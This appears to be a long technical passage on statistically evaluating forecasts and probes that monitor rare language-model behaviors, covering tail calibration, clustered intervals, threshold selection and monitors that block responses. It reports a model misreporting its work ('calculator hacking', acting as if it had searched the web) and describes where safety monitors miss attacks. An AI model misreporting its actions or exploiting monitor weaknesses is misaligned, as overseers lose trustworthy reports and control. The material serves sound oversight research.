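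However, weighting a score doesn't add evidence about extremes. The forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, barely worse than the perfect one. In several of the simulations, comparisons using the ordinary log score detected a real difference at least as often as those using weighted scores. Evaluators should use a threshold-weighted score because large values matter more, and shouldn't expect it to need less data.

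### Tail calibration

A forecast can be well calibrated overall but wrong about extremes, because so few cases are extreme. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks for outcomes above a high threshold t. The first compares how often outcomes exceed t with the average forecast probability that they would. The second uses a probability integral transform (PIT) histogram to compare the sizes of the outcomes above t with the forecast distribution for values above t.

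Suppose a probe assigns an average probability of 0.5 percent to spending above $1,000. About 50 of 10,000 independent runs should then exceed that amount. If 80 do, the probe understates their frequency by a factor of 1.6. The evaluator then compares each of the 80 amounts with the part of that run's forecast above $1,000. If well over a tenth of the amounts fall in the highest tenth of their forecasts, the probe also understates how expensive such runs become. Selecting runs by outcome doesn't bias this second check, because the evaluator restricts the forecasts to values above $1,000 as well.

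Both checks are necessary. A forecast that makes every large value half as likely as it should be has the right distribution of sizes but fails the first check. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster that has the correct average frequency at every threshold but assigns the high risks to the wrong cases and badly underestimates the large outcomes.

Proper scores can't replace these checks. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Changing a forecast only above a high enough value can make its far tail completely wrong while changing its expected score by an arbitrarily small amount. But evaluators can apply the checks only at thresholds that some outcomes exceed.

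Training a forecaster to be better calibrated on rare events may worsen its calibration on common ones. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) found that three kinds of UK wind forecasting model were miscalibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing tail miscalibration during training improved the forecasts of extreme winds but worsened calibration for ordinary winds.

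### Extremal dependence indices

Many scores for yes-or-no alarms shrink toward zero as an event becomes rarer, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecaster is worse or the event is merely less common. Ferro and Stephenson proposed the extremal dependence index in 2011 to avoid this. With H as the hit rate (the same as recall) and f as the false-alarm rate,

EDI = (ln f − ln H) / (ln f + ln H).

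It is 0 for random alarms, where H = f, and approaches 1 as forecasts improve. The following invented monitors raise as many alarms as there are events:

| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gilbert's score | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.49 | 0.057 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.17 | 0.00083 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 percent | 0.055 | 0.0000094 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

Gilbert's score, which he devised for Finley's tornado forecasts, falls by about 90 percent, while the EDI stays the same. Alarms can become less useful even when the EDI is constant. In the last row, the monitor misses more than 94 percent of events, and more than 94 percent of its alarms are false. The EDI is best for comparing alarm performance on milder and more severe versions of a behavior. It requires at least one hit and one false alarm, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, and it does not use the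 probabilities behind the alarms.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Even a very large test set may contain no examples of a behavior that will appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts whose behavior rates are low but not zero. They estimate θ for each of m test prompts, take the ten highest values and compute

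ψ = −ln(−ln θ)

for each. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest values of ψ rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives the rate that only 1 in n prompts should exceed, which serves as a forecast of the highest rate among n prompts.

For example, suppose that 1 in 100 prompts has a rate above 10^(−6) and 1 in 1,000 has a rate above 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

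To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and tested them on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest rate was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more than that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the values of ψ, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

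The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with 50 percent for an unbiased method, but even perfect forecasts of their quantity would be too low about 63 percent of the time. They forecast the rate that 1 in n prompts exceeds, and when n is large, at least one of n sampled prompts exceeds that rate with this probability, given by 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The method therefore leans further toward overestimation, the less dangerous error in a safety forecast, than the comparison with 50 percent suggests.

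Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed without sampling, in place of the rate of all harmful answers. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest rate would exceed 0.5. The test prompts always came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast, and the larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work with billions of requests or with users who change their tactics.

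Better estimates of θ for individual prompts would help both this method and the verification of probes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched counts from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An evaluator could use such estimates to label prompts for a probe. However, the comparison left out prompts with no harmful response among the 10,000, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates.

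Any estimated rate also depends on which prompts it covers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. The paper recommends using the results to compare models under controlled conditions, not to estimate how often users will see such answers.

### Checking forecasts against real use

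Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and used the frequency of each kind of misbehavior in these responses as the forecast for real use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the outcomes, though the model was already in use.

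They scored the forecasts with the log score. To avoid forecasts of exactly 0, they converted each simulated count of K cases in N responses into a forecast of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

The persistence baseline predicted that each kind of behavior would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. The simulation beat this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had smaller errors for 8. But an evaluator can't know in advance which rates will change, so this doesn't make up for the overall result.

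The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

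## Testing whether a difference in scores is real

Recalibrating the example probe lowers its Brier score from 0.126 to 0.1232, but a different set of 200 prompts might have shown a larger improvement or none at all. To judge whether the difference is real, an evaluator needs to know how many independent observations the test set contains, which is usually far fewer than the number of rollouts.

### What 2,000 rollouts are worth

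Rollouts from one prompt share its behavior rate θ, so their outcomes tend to agree. The covariance between two rollouts of the same prompt equals the variance of θ across prompts, 0.12, and each outcome has a variance of 0.21. The intra-prompt correlation is therefore the same ratio as the skill ceiling:

ρ = 0.12 / 0.21 = 0.57.

With K rollouts from each of N prompts, the variance of the estimated base rate is

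(0.21 / NK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

In the running example, the term in square brackets is 1 + 9 × 0.571 = 6.14. The 2,000 outcomes therefore carry as much information about the base rate as about 326 independent ones (2,000/6.14). Unlimited rollouts from the same 200 prompts would raise this number only to 350.

Treating the rollouts as independent would make the base rate's standard error 60 percent too small (0.010 instead of 0.025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

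Related prompts also make the standard error too small if they are treated as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups of questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the naive one. On 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem.

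Successive prefixes of one response are even more alike, because each contains all the text of the one before it. A probe that misjudges a response at its tenth sentence will probably misjudge it at the eleventh. Kortukov and colleagues tested each probe on prefixes from 100 prompts, so they had at most 100 independent cases, however many sentences the responses contained.

### Comparing two forecasts on the same prompts

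An evaluator should score both forecasts on the same rollouts and analyze the differences. A hard prompt raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared variation. If d is the difference in average score for one prompt, the standard error of the mean difference is

√(variance of d across prompts / N).

For the example probe and its recalibrated version, with the correction fitted on other prompts, pairing matters a great deal:

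| Method | Standard error | 95 percent interval for the improvement of 0.0028 | Prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as unrelated | 0.0158 | −0.028 to 0.034 | About 50,000 |
| Use paired differences | 0.0019 | −0.001 to 0.007 | About 760 |

Even the paired interval includes zero, so 200 prompts can't establish that recalibration helps. They do make an improvement larger than about 0.007 unlikely.

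Checking whether two separate intervals overlap loses this advantage. In *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, Jolliffe and Ebert recommend an interval for the difference in scores instead, because it detects real differences more often.

Extra rollouts also help more in paired comparisons than in estimating the base rate. Going from one rollout per prompt to ten cuts the variance of a paired comparison by 62 percent, compared with 39 percent for the base rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern when comparing language models. On a coding test of 164 problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

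### The prompt bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data. For a probe, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put all prompts from one family (paraphrases, translations or copies of one template) into the same part of the data, either training, validation or test.
2. Score the probe and the baseline on every test rollout, and average each one's scores within each prompt.
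3. Draw N prompts at random from the N test prompts, with replacement, keeping both forecasts' scores for every prompt drawn. If the prompts come in families, draw whole families.
4. Compute the mean difference and the skill score from the averages in this new sample.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of each quantity.

The evaluator should not also resample rollouts within each prompt. The differences between prompts' observed averages already include the noise from sampling rollouts, so resampling them would count that noise twice.

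The table gives approximate intervals for the running example, calculated from the variances:

| Quantity | Estimate | Rollouts treated as independent | Whole prompts resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Probe's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.116 to 0.136 | 0.103 to 0.149 |
| Improvement over the base-rate forecast | 0.084 | 0.073 to 0.095 | 0.060 to 0.108 |
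| Skill score | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The probe clearly beats the base rate, but its skill could plausibly be 0.30 or 0.50. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages because the standard-error formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for skill scores, AUROC and correlations, which have more complicated formulas. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

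The number of groups matters more than the number of rows. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. It resamples 20 whole test runs because the steps within a run are not independent. With 20 groups, a percentile interval for an average is about 9 percent too narrow, even if the data are normally distributed.

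In some data sets, each example belongs to two kinds of group at once. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), 6,000 test answers came from using the same 300 combinations of prompts with each of 20 secret words. The paper repeated its comparisons by resampling the words alone, and again by resampling the words and both kinds of prompt together. Combining each of 20 requests with the same 15 jailbreak templates produces data with the same structure, and resampling only the requests would leave out the uncertainty about the templates.

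### The Diebold–Mariano test

Weather and economic forecasts arrive in order, so there are no separate prompts to resample. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test for this situation. It works with many kinds of score and allows forecast errors to be correlated over time and between the two forecasters. If d̄ is the mean score difference over n occasions, the test statistic is

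t = d̄ / √(σ² / n), with σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_(k−1)).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γ_j is the covariance between differences j time steps apart, and k is the number of steps between a forecast and its outcome. In large samples, a value of t beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The sum stops at k − 1 because forecasts made k or more steps apart don't overlap. Suppose a service forecasts three days ahead. A surprise on Wednesday can throw off both Monday's forecast for Thursday and Tuesday's forecast for Friday. Thursday's forecast for Sunday doesn't overlap with Monday's, because Monday's forecast period has ended by the time it is made. Lerch and colleagues note that real forecasts may be correlated for longer than this, and describe a version that includes more time steps, with declining weights.

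If the correlation between differences is 0.5 after one day, 0.25 after two and so on, the true variance of the mean is three times the value calculated by ignoring the correlation. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that when the correlation is very strong, the test first loses the ability to detect real differences and then, past a certain point, gives significant results when no difference exists.

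Independently sampled prompts have no time order, so every covariance after γ₀ is zero. The Diebold–Mariano test on prompt averages is then the same as the paired test above, and the prompt bootstrap can replace it. Applying the time-series formula to a file of individual rollouts would wrongly treat the last rollout of one prompt and the first of the next as neighbors. Resampling whole prompts allows for any pattern of correlation within a prompt, including correlation between sentences.

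Time order matters again once a monitor is in use, because users retry failed requests and a news event can produce thousands of similar prompts in a week. For deployment logs, the evaluator can apply the Diebold–Mariano test to daily averages or resample blocks of several days.

### Choosing the best of many probes

A researcher can easily train 100 probes, one for each combination of 25 layers and four token positions. If the researcher scores all of them on the test set and reports the best score, that score will overstate how well the probe performs on new prompts, because the probe was selected partly for happening to suit the test prompts.

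Suppose that m probes all have a true Brier score of 0.126, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.0118, as in the running example. If the errors are normally distributed and any two probes' errors have a correlation of r, the best score is on average too low by

e_m × 0.0118 × √(1 − r),

where e_m is the expected maximum of m independent standard normal values (1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500).

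| Probes tried | Best score if r = 0.9 | Apparent skill | Best score if r = 0.5 | Apparent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.40 | 0.126 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.43 | 0.113 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.44 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.115 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.52 |

No probe in the table is better than any other. Picking the highest score inflates it less when the probes make similar errors, as probes on neighboring layers probably do. Picking the best probe can also make a useless one look useful. With 50 positive and 150 negative cases, the best of 100 uninformative probes with independent errors would have an AUROC of about 0.62.

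The evaluator should choose the layer, position and probe type on validation prompts, then score only the chosen probe on the test prompts. Choosing the probe with the best test score inflates that score, and bootstrapping doesn't correct this because the interval is centered on the inflated score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does something similar with cross-validation. It keeps all attempts at one task in the same fold and tunes each probe on further splits within the training data.

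*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) picks the direction in activation space that best separates 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, then measures the separation on those same pairs, which inflates the result. For one Llama model, the measured separation was 8.37 standard deviations, above its 95 percent bootstrap interval (3.64 to 7.95). The paper attributes this to choosing the direction that maximizes separation. Measuring the separation on new pairs would give a fairer estimate.

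Testing on several data sets can show that a probe's high score on one of them was luck. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes at several token positions to forecast whether a model would later produce a particular marker. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but was below chance on another. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and on two of them its interval included chance. Because 0.661 is the highest of many medians, the probe would probably score somewhat lower on new benchmarks.

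Looking for the first layer where a probe works carries a similar risk. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) first looked for the earliest of five depths at which a probe's AUROC reached 0.65. It then tested 21 depths, fitting 588 probes in total, and required two successive depths to pass. If an uninformative probe had a 5 percent chance of passing at each depth, independently, at least one of the 21 would pass 66 percent of the time, but two in a row would pass only about 5 percent of the time. Errors at neighboring depths are likely to be correlated, so requiring two in a row gives less protection than this.

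An evaluator can also test a whole sweep of positions at once. For each prompt, the evaluator tosses one coin to decide whether to swap the probe's scores with the baseline's at every position. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the probe's biggest advantage at any position would be by chance.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared activation probes with a baseline built from the visible text at nine points in a model's reasoning. The probes had a higher AUROC at eight of the nine points, and their average advantage across all nine was 0.035. If the nine comparisons were independent, eight or more wins would happen by chance only 2 percent of the time, but all nine used the same responses. A permutation test of all nine points together gave a p-value of 0.063, and the difference was not significant at any single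 point. The result justifies collecting more data. The largest gain, 0.074 at 50 tokens, is a poor estimate of what a new test would find.

### What published intervals support

Levy and colleagues reported unusually complete intervals for their comparison of a trained forecaster with two frontier models. Their test of how removing parts of a prompt changes the answer had 16,320 scored segments from only 281 prompts, so they resampled prompts rather than segments. The interval for the correlation was 0.70 to 0.76 for the forecaster and 0.63 to 0.71 for GPT-5.4. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.09, which excludes zero.

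For forecasts of repeated answers, the gap over GPT-5.4 was 0.27, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.36. The frontier models had a slight advantage in these tests because the researchers used part of the evaluation data to choose the wording of the models' instructions. The intervals therefore support the claim that the forecaster was more accurate on this mixture of three data sets.

Levy and colleagues tested whether further training helps a forecaster adapt to a new data set, but they had only three data sets to test on. Adaptation helped in all three, but these results don't show how well it would do on a fourth. A one-sided sign test with three cases can't give a p-value below 0.125. Their bootstrap interval for the average gain in the prompt-removal task, 0.196 to 0.273, is also less convincing than it looks. A 95 percent percentile interval from resampling three values always runs from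 the smallest to the largest, and for a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true average only 75 percent of the time.

Error bars from repeated training don't measure how much a score would change with new prompts. For their tests across models, He and Jiralerspong show one standard deviation over three divisions of the rollouts or three random initializations, so their bars indicate only how much the results depend on those choices. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a simple rule based on length, using averages over five training runs, without a paired interval. The probe they trained on rollout rates did worse than the rule in all five runs, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the gap. But all five runs used the same test problems, and a different set could shift every run in the same direction.

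Even a correct prompt bootstrap leaves out some uncertainty. *Nudgeability* (2026), a study of how confidence signals affect reasoning models, resampled problems 20,000 times and states that its intervals don't cover changes in the model version, the serving software or the random seeds. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* lists the training data, the split and the choice of test design as sources of uncertainty outside its interval. An evaluator who wants to claim that one type of probe is better than another, not just that one trained probe beat another, should retrain both types on several samples of training prompts and include the resulting variation in the comparison.

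## Checking forecasts that a monitor acts on

A developer who uses a probe to decide which responses to review or block cares most about the errors that change those decisions. Acting on the probe's forecasts also makes them harder to check, because nobody sees how a blocked response would have ended.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that reviewing a response costs C whatever the reviewer finds, and that the review prevents a loss of L if the response shows the behavior. When the behavior has probability q, a review costs C, and leaving the response alone costs qL on average. The developer should therefore review when

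q > C/L.

If a review costs 1 and a miss causes a loss of 20, the threshold is 0.05. L includes only the loss that a review can prevent, so if reviewers overlook half of the bad responses, L falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 0.10.

Suppose that a probe gives a forecast of 0.02 to responses whose true rate is 0.08. The developer does not review them and loses 1.6 per response on average, instead of the 1 per response that reviewing them would have taken. A forecast of 0.50 for responses whose true rate is 0.90 is a much larger error, but it is harmless because the developer would review those responses at either forecast.

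### Relative value

Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, measured how much the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are worth to users with different costs and losses. Increasing the number of simulations in each forecast from 10 to 50 changed standard skill measures little but substantially benefited a range of users.

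As Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*, the relative value of a forecast is

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect),

where each E is an average expense per case. E_base is the expense of someone who knows only the base rate and so either always acts or never does, whichever is cheaper. E_perfect is the expense of someone who acts only when the event is going to happen.

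In the running example, a review costs 1 and a loss costs 20, so reviewing everything costs 1 per response. The monitor skips review for the 100 of 200 prompts where the probe forecasts 0.03. The average behavior rate on those prompts is 0.04, so their expected cost is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 per response. The average cost across all 200 prompts is therefore 0.90. Perfect foresight would reduce it to 0.30, so V = (1 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.14. The probe's Brier skill is 0.40.

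The value changes with the ratio of cost to loss:

| C/L | Value of the probe | Value after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | −0.22 | 0 |

Recalibration helps only when the threshold lies between a forecast and the actual frequency of the behavior among prompts with that forecast. For example, with a threshold of 0.37, the developer skips the 60 prompts with a forecast of 0.35, although their average rate is 0.40.

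Yes-or-no alarms are most valuable when C/L equals the base rate. Their value is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, the measure Peirce proposed for scoring Finley's tornado forecasts. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score equals the overall value to a group of users whose C/L ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Real users' cost-loss ratios are rarely spread so evenly. The studies that Richardson cites found ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. For heavy rain that fell on 2 percent of occasions, ECMWF's forecasts had a Brier skill of only 0.06 but a value of about 0.6 to the users they suited best. A probe for a rare behavior could likewise have a low Brier skill and still save a developer a lot of money if a miss costs far more than a review.

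### Murphy diagrams

A developer may not know the exact ratio, or several teams may use the same probe with different ratios. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose plotting the average loss at every threshold, in a graph they call a Murphy diagram. For a threshold t, each case scores

- t if the forecast is above t and the behavior doesn't occur
- 1 − t if the forecast is at or below t and the behavior occurs
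- 0 otherwise.

This is the loss in excess of perfect foresight, in units of L. An unnecessary review adds t. A miss adds 1 − t, because it loses 1 where perfect foresight would have lost only t to a review. Relative value is therefore a skill score computed at a single threshold, and the Brier score is twice the area under the curve of excess loss against t, taken over all thresholds.

Suppose a second probe for the running example forecasts 0 for 90 of the harmless prompts and 0.545 for each of the other 110 prompts, which is their average rate. Its Brier score is 0.136, worse than the first probe's 0.126.

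| Threshold | Base-rate forecast | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.0125 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

The second probe is much better for a developer with a threshold of 0.05, despite its Brier score, because it identifies a large group of prompts that are safe to skip. The first probe is better at thresholds between 0.40 and 0.80.

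When one probe's curve is never above another's, that probe is at least as good under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues show that comparing the curves at a finite number of thresholds is enough to check this for a given data set. They also plot the difference between two curves with a 95 percent confidence band. For rollouts, an evaluator should compute that band by resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's rollouts together.

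### A fixed review budget

The team described earlier, which has time to read 50 responses a day, needs only the ranking of the forecasts if every review takes the same time and prevents the same loss.

When losses differ, ranking responses by probability is no longer enough. A 2 percent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 is worth 20 in expectation, while a 50 percent chance of preventing a loss of 20 is worth only 10. The team also needs probabilities to decide whether 50 is the right number of responses to read. The fiftieth response may have a risk of 0.02 on a quiet day and not be worth reading, while on a busy day hundreds of responses with risks above 0.05 may go unread.

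McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used a larger model to recheck a fixed share of conversations. Because the probe's calibration was imperfect, they chose the conversations whose scores ranked closest to the median, rather than those closest to 0.5. Half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only 1 percent of real conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary harmless one, and the same rule would send the wrong conversations to the larger model.

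### How developers judged monitors in 2025 and 2026

Most published evaluations of monitoring probes report how well a probe ranks cases or its error rates at a threshold. McKenzie and colleagues reported AUROC and the share of high-stakes cases detected when 1 percent of low-stakes cases raise an alarm. At that false-alarm rate, their best probe detected 43 percent of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55 percent.

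Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error on validation data. The false-alarm rate for ordinary requests had a weight of 50, and the share of attacks missed had a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates instead of counts, how much one missed attack counts relative to one false alarm depends on how common attacks are. A missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10 times as much if one in 100 is.

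Kramár and colleagues also used two thresholds on the probe's score. They accepted the probe's classification when the score was very high or very low, and sent the cases in between to a language model. With about 8 percent of cases sent on, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also starts with a probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "calibrated" to mean that they set a classifier's threshold to flag a chosen share of ordinary conversations, such as 0.1 percent. This controls the number of refusals but doesn't make the scores accurate probabilities.

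Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe in a way that discourages forecasting. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. If the two continuations are equally likely, the correct forecast of harm during the shared opening is 0.5, and training with the ordinary log score would push the probe toward that value. They wanted a low score there because nothing harmful had happened yet, so they gave most of the training weight to the highest-scoring tokens. This suits a system that blocks harmful text as it appears, but it means the probe's output is not the probability that harm will follow.

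#### Thresholds on new data

A threshold may produce a different false-alarm rate on new data than on the data used to set it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed thresholds on one set of cases and tested them on another. Thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced about 2 percent on a benchmark of high-stakes conversations and 19 to 20 percent on AgentDojo, where agents encounter malicious instructions while using tools. One AgentDojo probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack.

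*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that a threshold set for a 10 percent false alarm rate produced a rate of only 1.3 percent, and the monitor using it missed 46 percent of the harmful transcripts. The benchmark also records whether each alarm comes early, on time or late, which matters because a late alarm may be useless.

Gao points out that false alarms often disrupt whole tasks, while researchers measure them per step. If each step of a harmless ten-step task has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 40 percent of such tasks will trigger at least one. Gao also calculates that showing with 95 percent confidence that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, in line with the 3/N rule. One of the four data sets had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it.

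#### Checks of the probabilities

A few researchers have checked the probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues drew reliability diagrams whose curves lay mostly above the diagonal, so the forecasts were generally too low for their balanced test sets. With fewer high-stakes cases in deployment, the same forecasts could be too high unless the developer corrected them for the base rate.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines detectors of rule violations in 20 domains. After Platt scaling, their expected calibration error was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains. The average error across domains is about three times the 0.05 threshold in the cost-loss example, so it could easily change which cases a developer reviews.

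*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a monitor of language models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. It reports a reliability diagram, a calibration error of 0.104 and a Brier score of 0.204, the lowest of the methods compared. But at a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the monitor missed 71 percent of positive cases.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

All these tests rely on cases where the monitor did not interfere. If the developer in the running example starts blocking the 40 prompts with a forecast of 0.90, the outcomes needed to verify those forecasts never occur.

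If the log records each blocked response as harmless, the observed frequency of harmful responses among prompts with a forecast of 0.90 falls to 0. The probe's Brier score rises from 0.126 to 0.254, although its forecasts haven't changed. Leaving out the blocked responses is also misleading. The base rate among the remaining 160 prompts is 0.175, and the probe's skill on them is 0.20, half its skill on the full set.

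If a developer retrains the probe on a log that labels blocked responses as 0, the new probe will learn to assign low probabilities to the riskiest prompts. The developer will then stop blocking them, and the behavior will return.

When a monitor rewrites a response, it changes the outcome instead of hiding it, so acting on a forecast can make the forecast wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this a self-defeating prophecy. Their example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads governments to prevent the rise.

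A monitor can create the same problem, where every possible forecast is wrong. Suppose a response will always be deceptive if left alone and never deceptive if rewritten, and the monitor rewrites it whenever the forecast probability of deception exceeds 0.5. A forecast above 0.5 triggers the rewrite, so the final response is not deceptive and the forecast was too high. With a forecast of 0.5 or less, the monitor leaves the deceptive response in place, so the forecast was too low.

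The solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each action. Here the correct forecasts are 1 if the monitor leaves the response alone and 0 if the monitor rewrites it. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts are well defined when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. This condition fails if, for example, a human editor sees the probability and makes heavier changes when it is high. The probes in the earlier sections forecast what happens without intervention, so an evaluator should compare their forecasts only with outcomes from cases where nobody intervened.

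### Why ordinary scores fail, and two remedies

Conditional forecasts don't solve the whole problem, because the evaluator sees the outcome of only one action. Suppose that a response has a 30 percent chance of being deceptive if left alone and no chance if blocked, and that the monitor blocks it when the first forecast exceeds 0.5:

| Forecast if left alone | Forecast if blocked | Action | Expected Brier score |
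|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 0 | Leave alone | 0.21 |
| 0.90 (wrong) | 0 | Block | 0 |

The wrong forecast gets a perfect score because it leads to an action whose result is easy to predict, and nobody tests the forecast itself. A developer who chooses among probes by their scores in live use could pick the one that causes the most unnecessary blocking.

Boeken and colleagues prove that switching to another standard score can't solve this in general. Their theorem covers scores, such as the Brier and log scores, under which some events are easier to predict than others. For any such score, some way of choosing actions makes a wrong forecast score better than every correct one, even when the evaluator checks only the forecast for the action taken. This can happen when correct forecasts lead to an action with unpredictable results and a wrong forecast leads to one with predictable results.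 The theorem doesn't show that a particular monitor has this problem, because it proves only that some way of choosing actions causes it.

The first remedy is to score each forecast by the benefit of the action it leads to. For a monitor, this means adding up the losses from reviews and misses. The forecasts that score best then lead to the best decisions, but forecasts that lead to the same decision get the same score, such as 0.06 and 0.99 with a threshold of 0.05. Boeken and colleagues add a small multiple of an ordinary proper score to separate them. The multiple must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, or a worse decision could score better. That difference is zero for a response whose risk is exactly C/L, so no multiple is small enough for every response near a monitor's threshold.

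The second remedy removes the advantage of outcomes that are easy to predict. For each action, the evaluator collects at least two outcomes and computes the same corrected squared error as for a prompt with several rollouts. In the example, the correct forecast scores 0 on average instead of 0.21.

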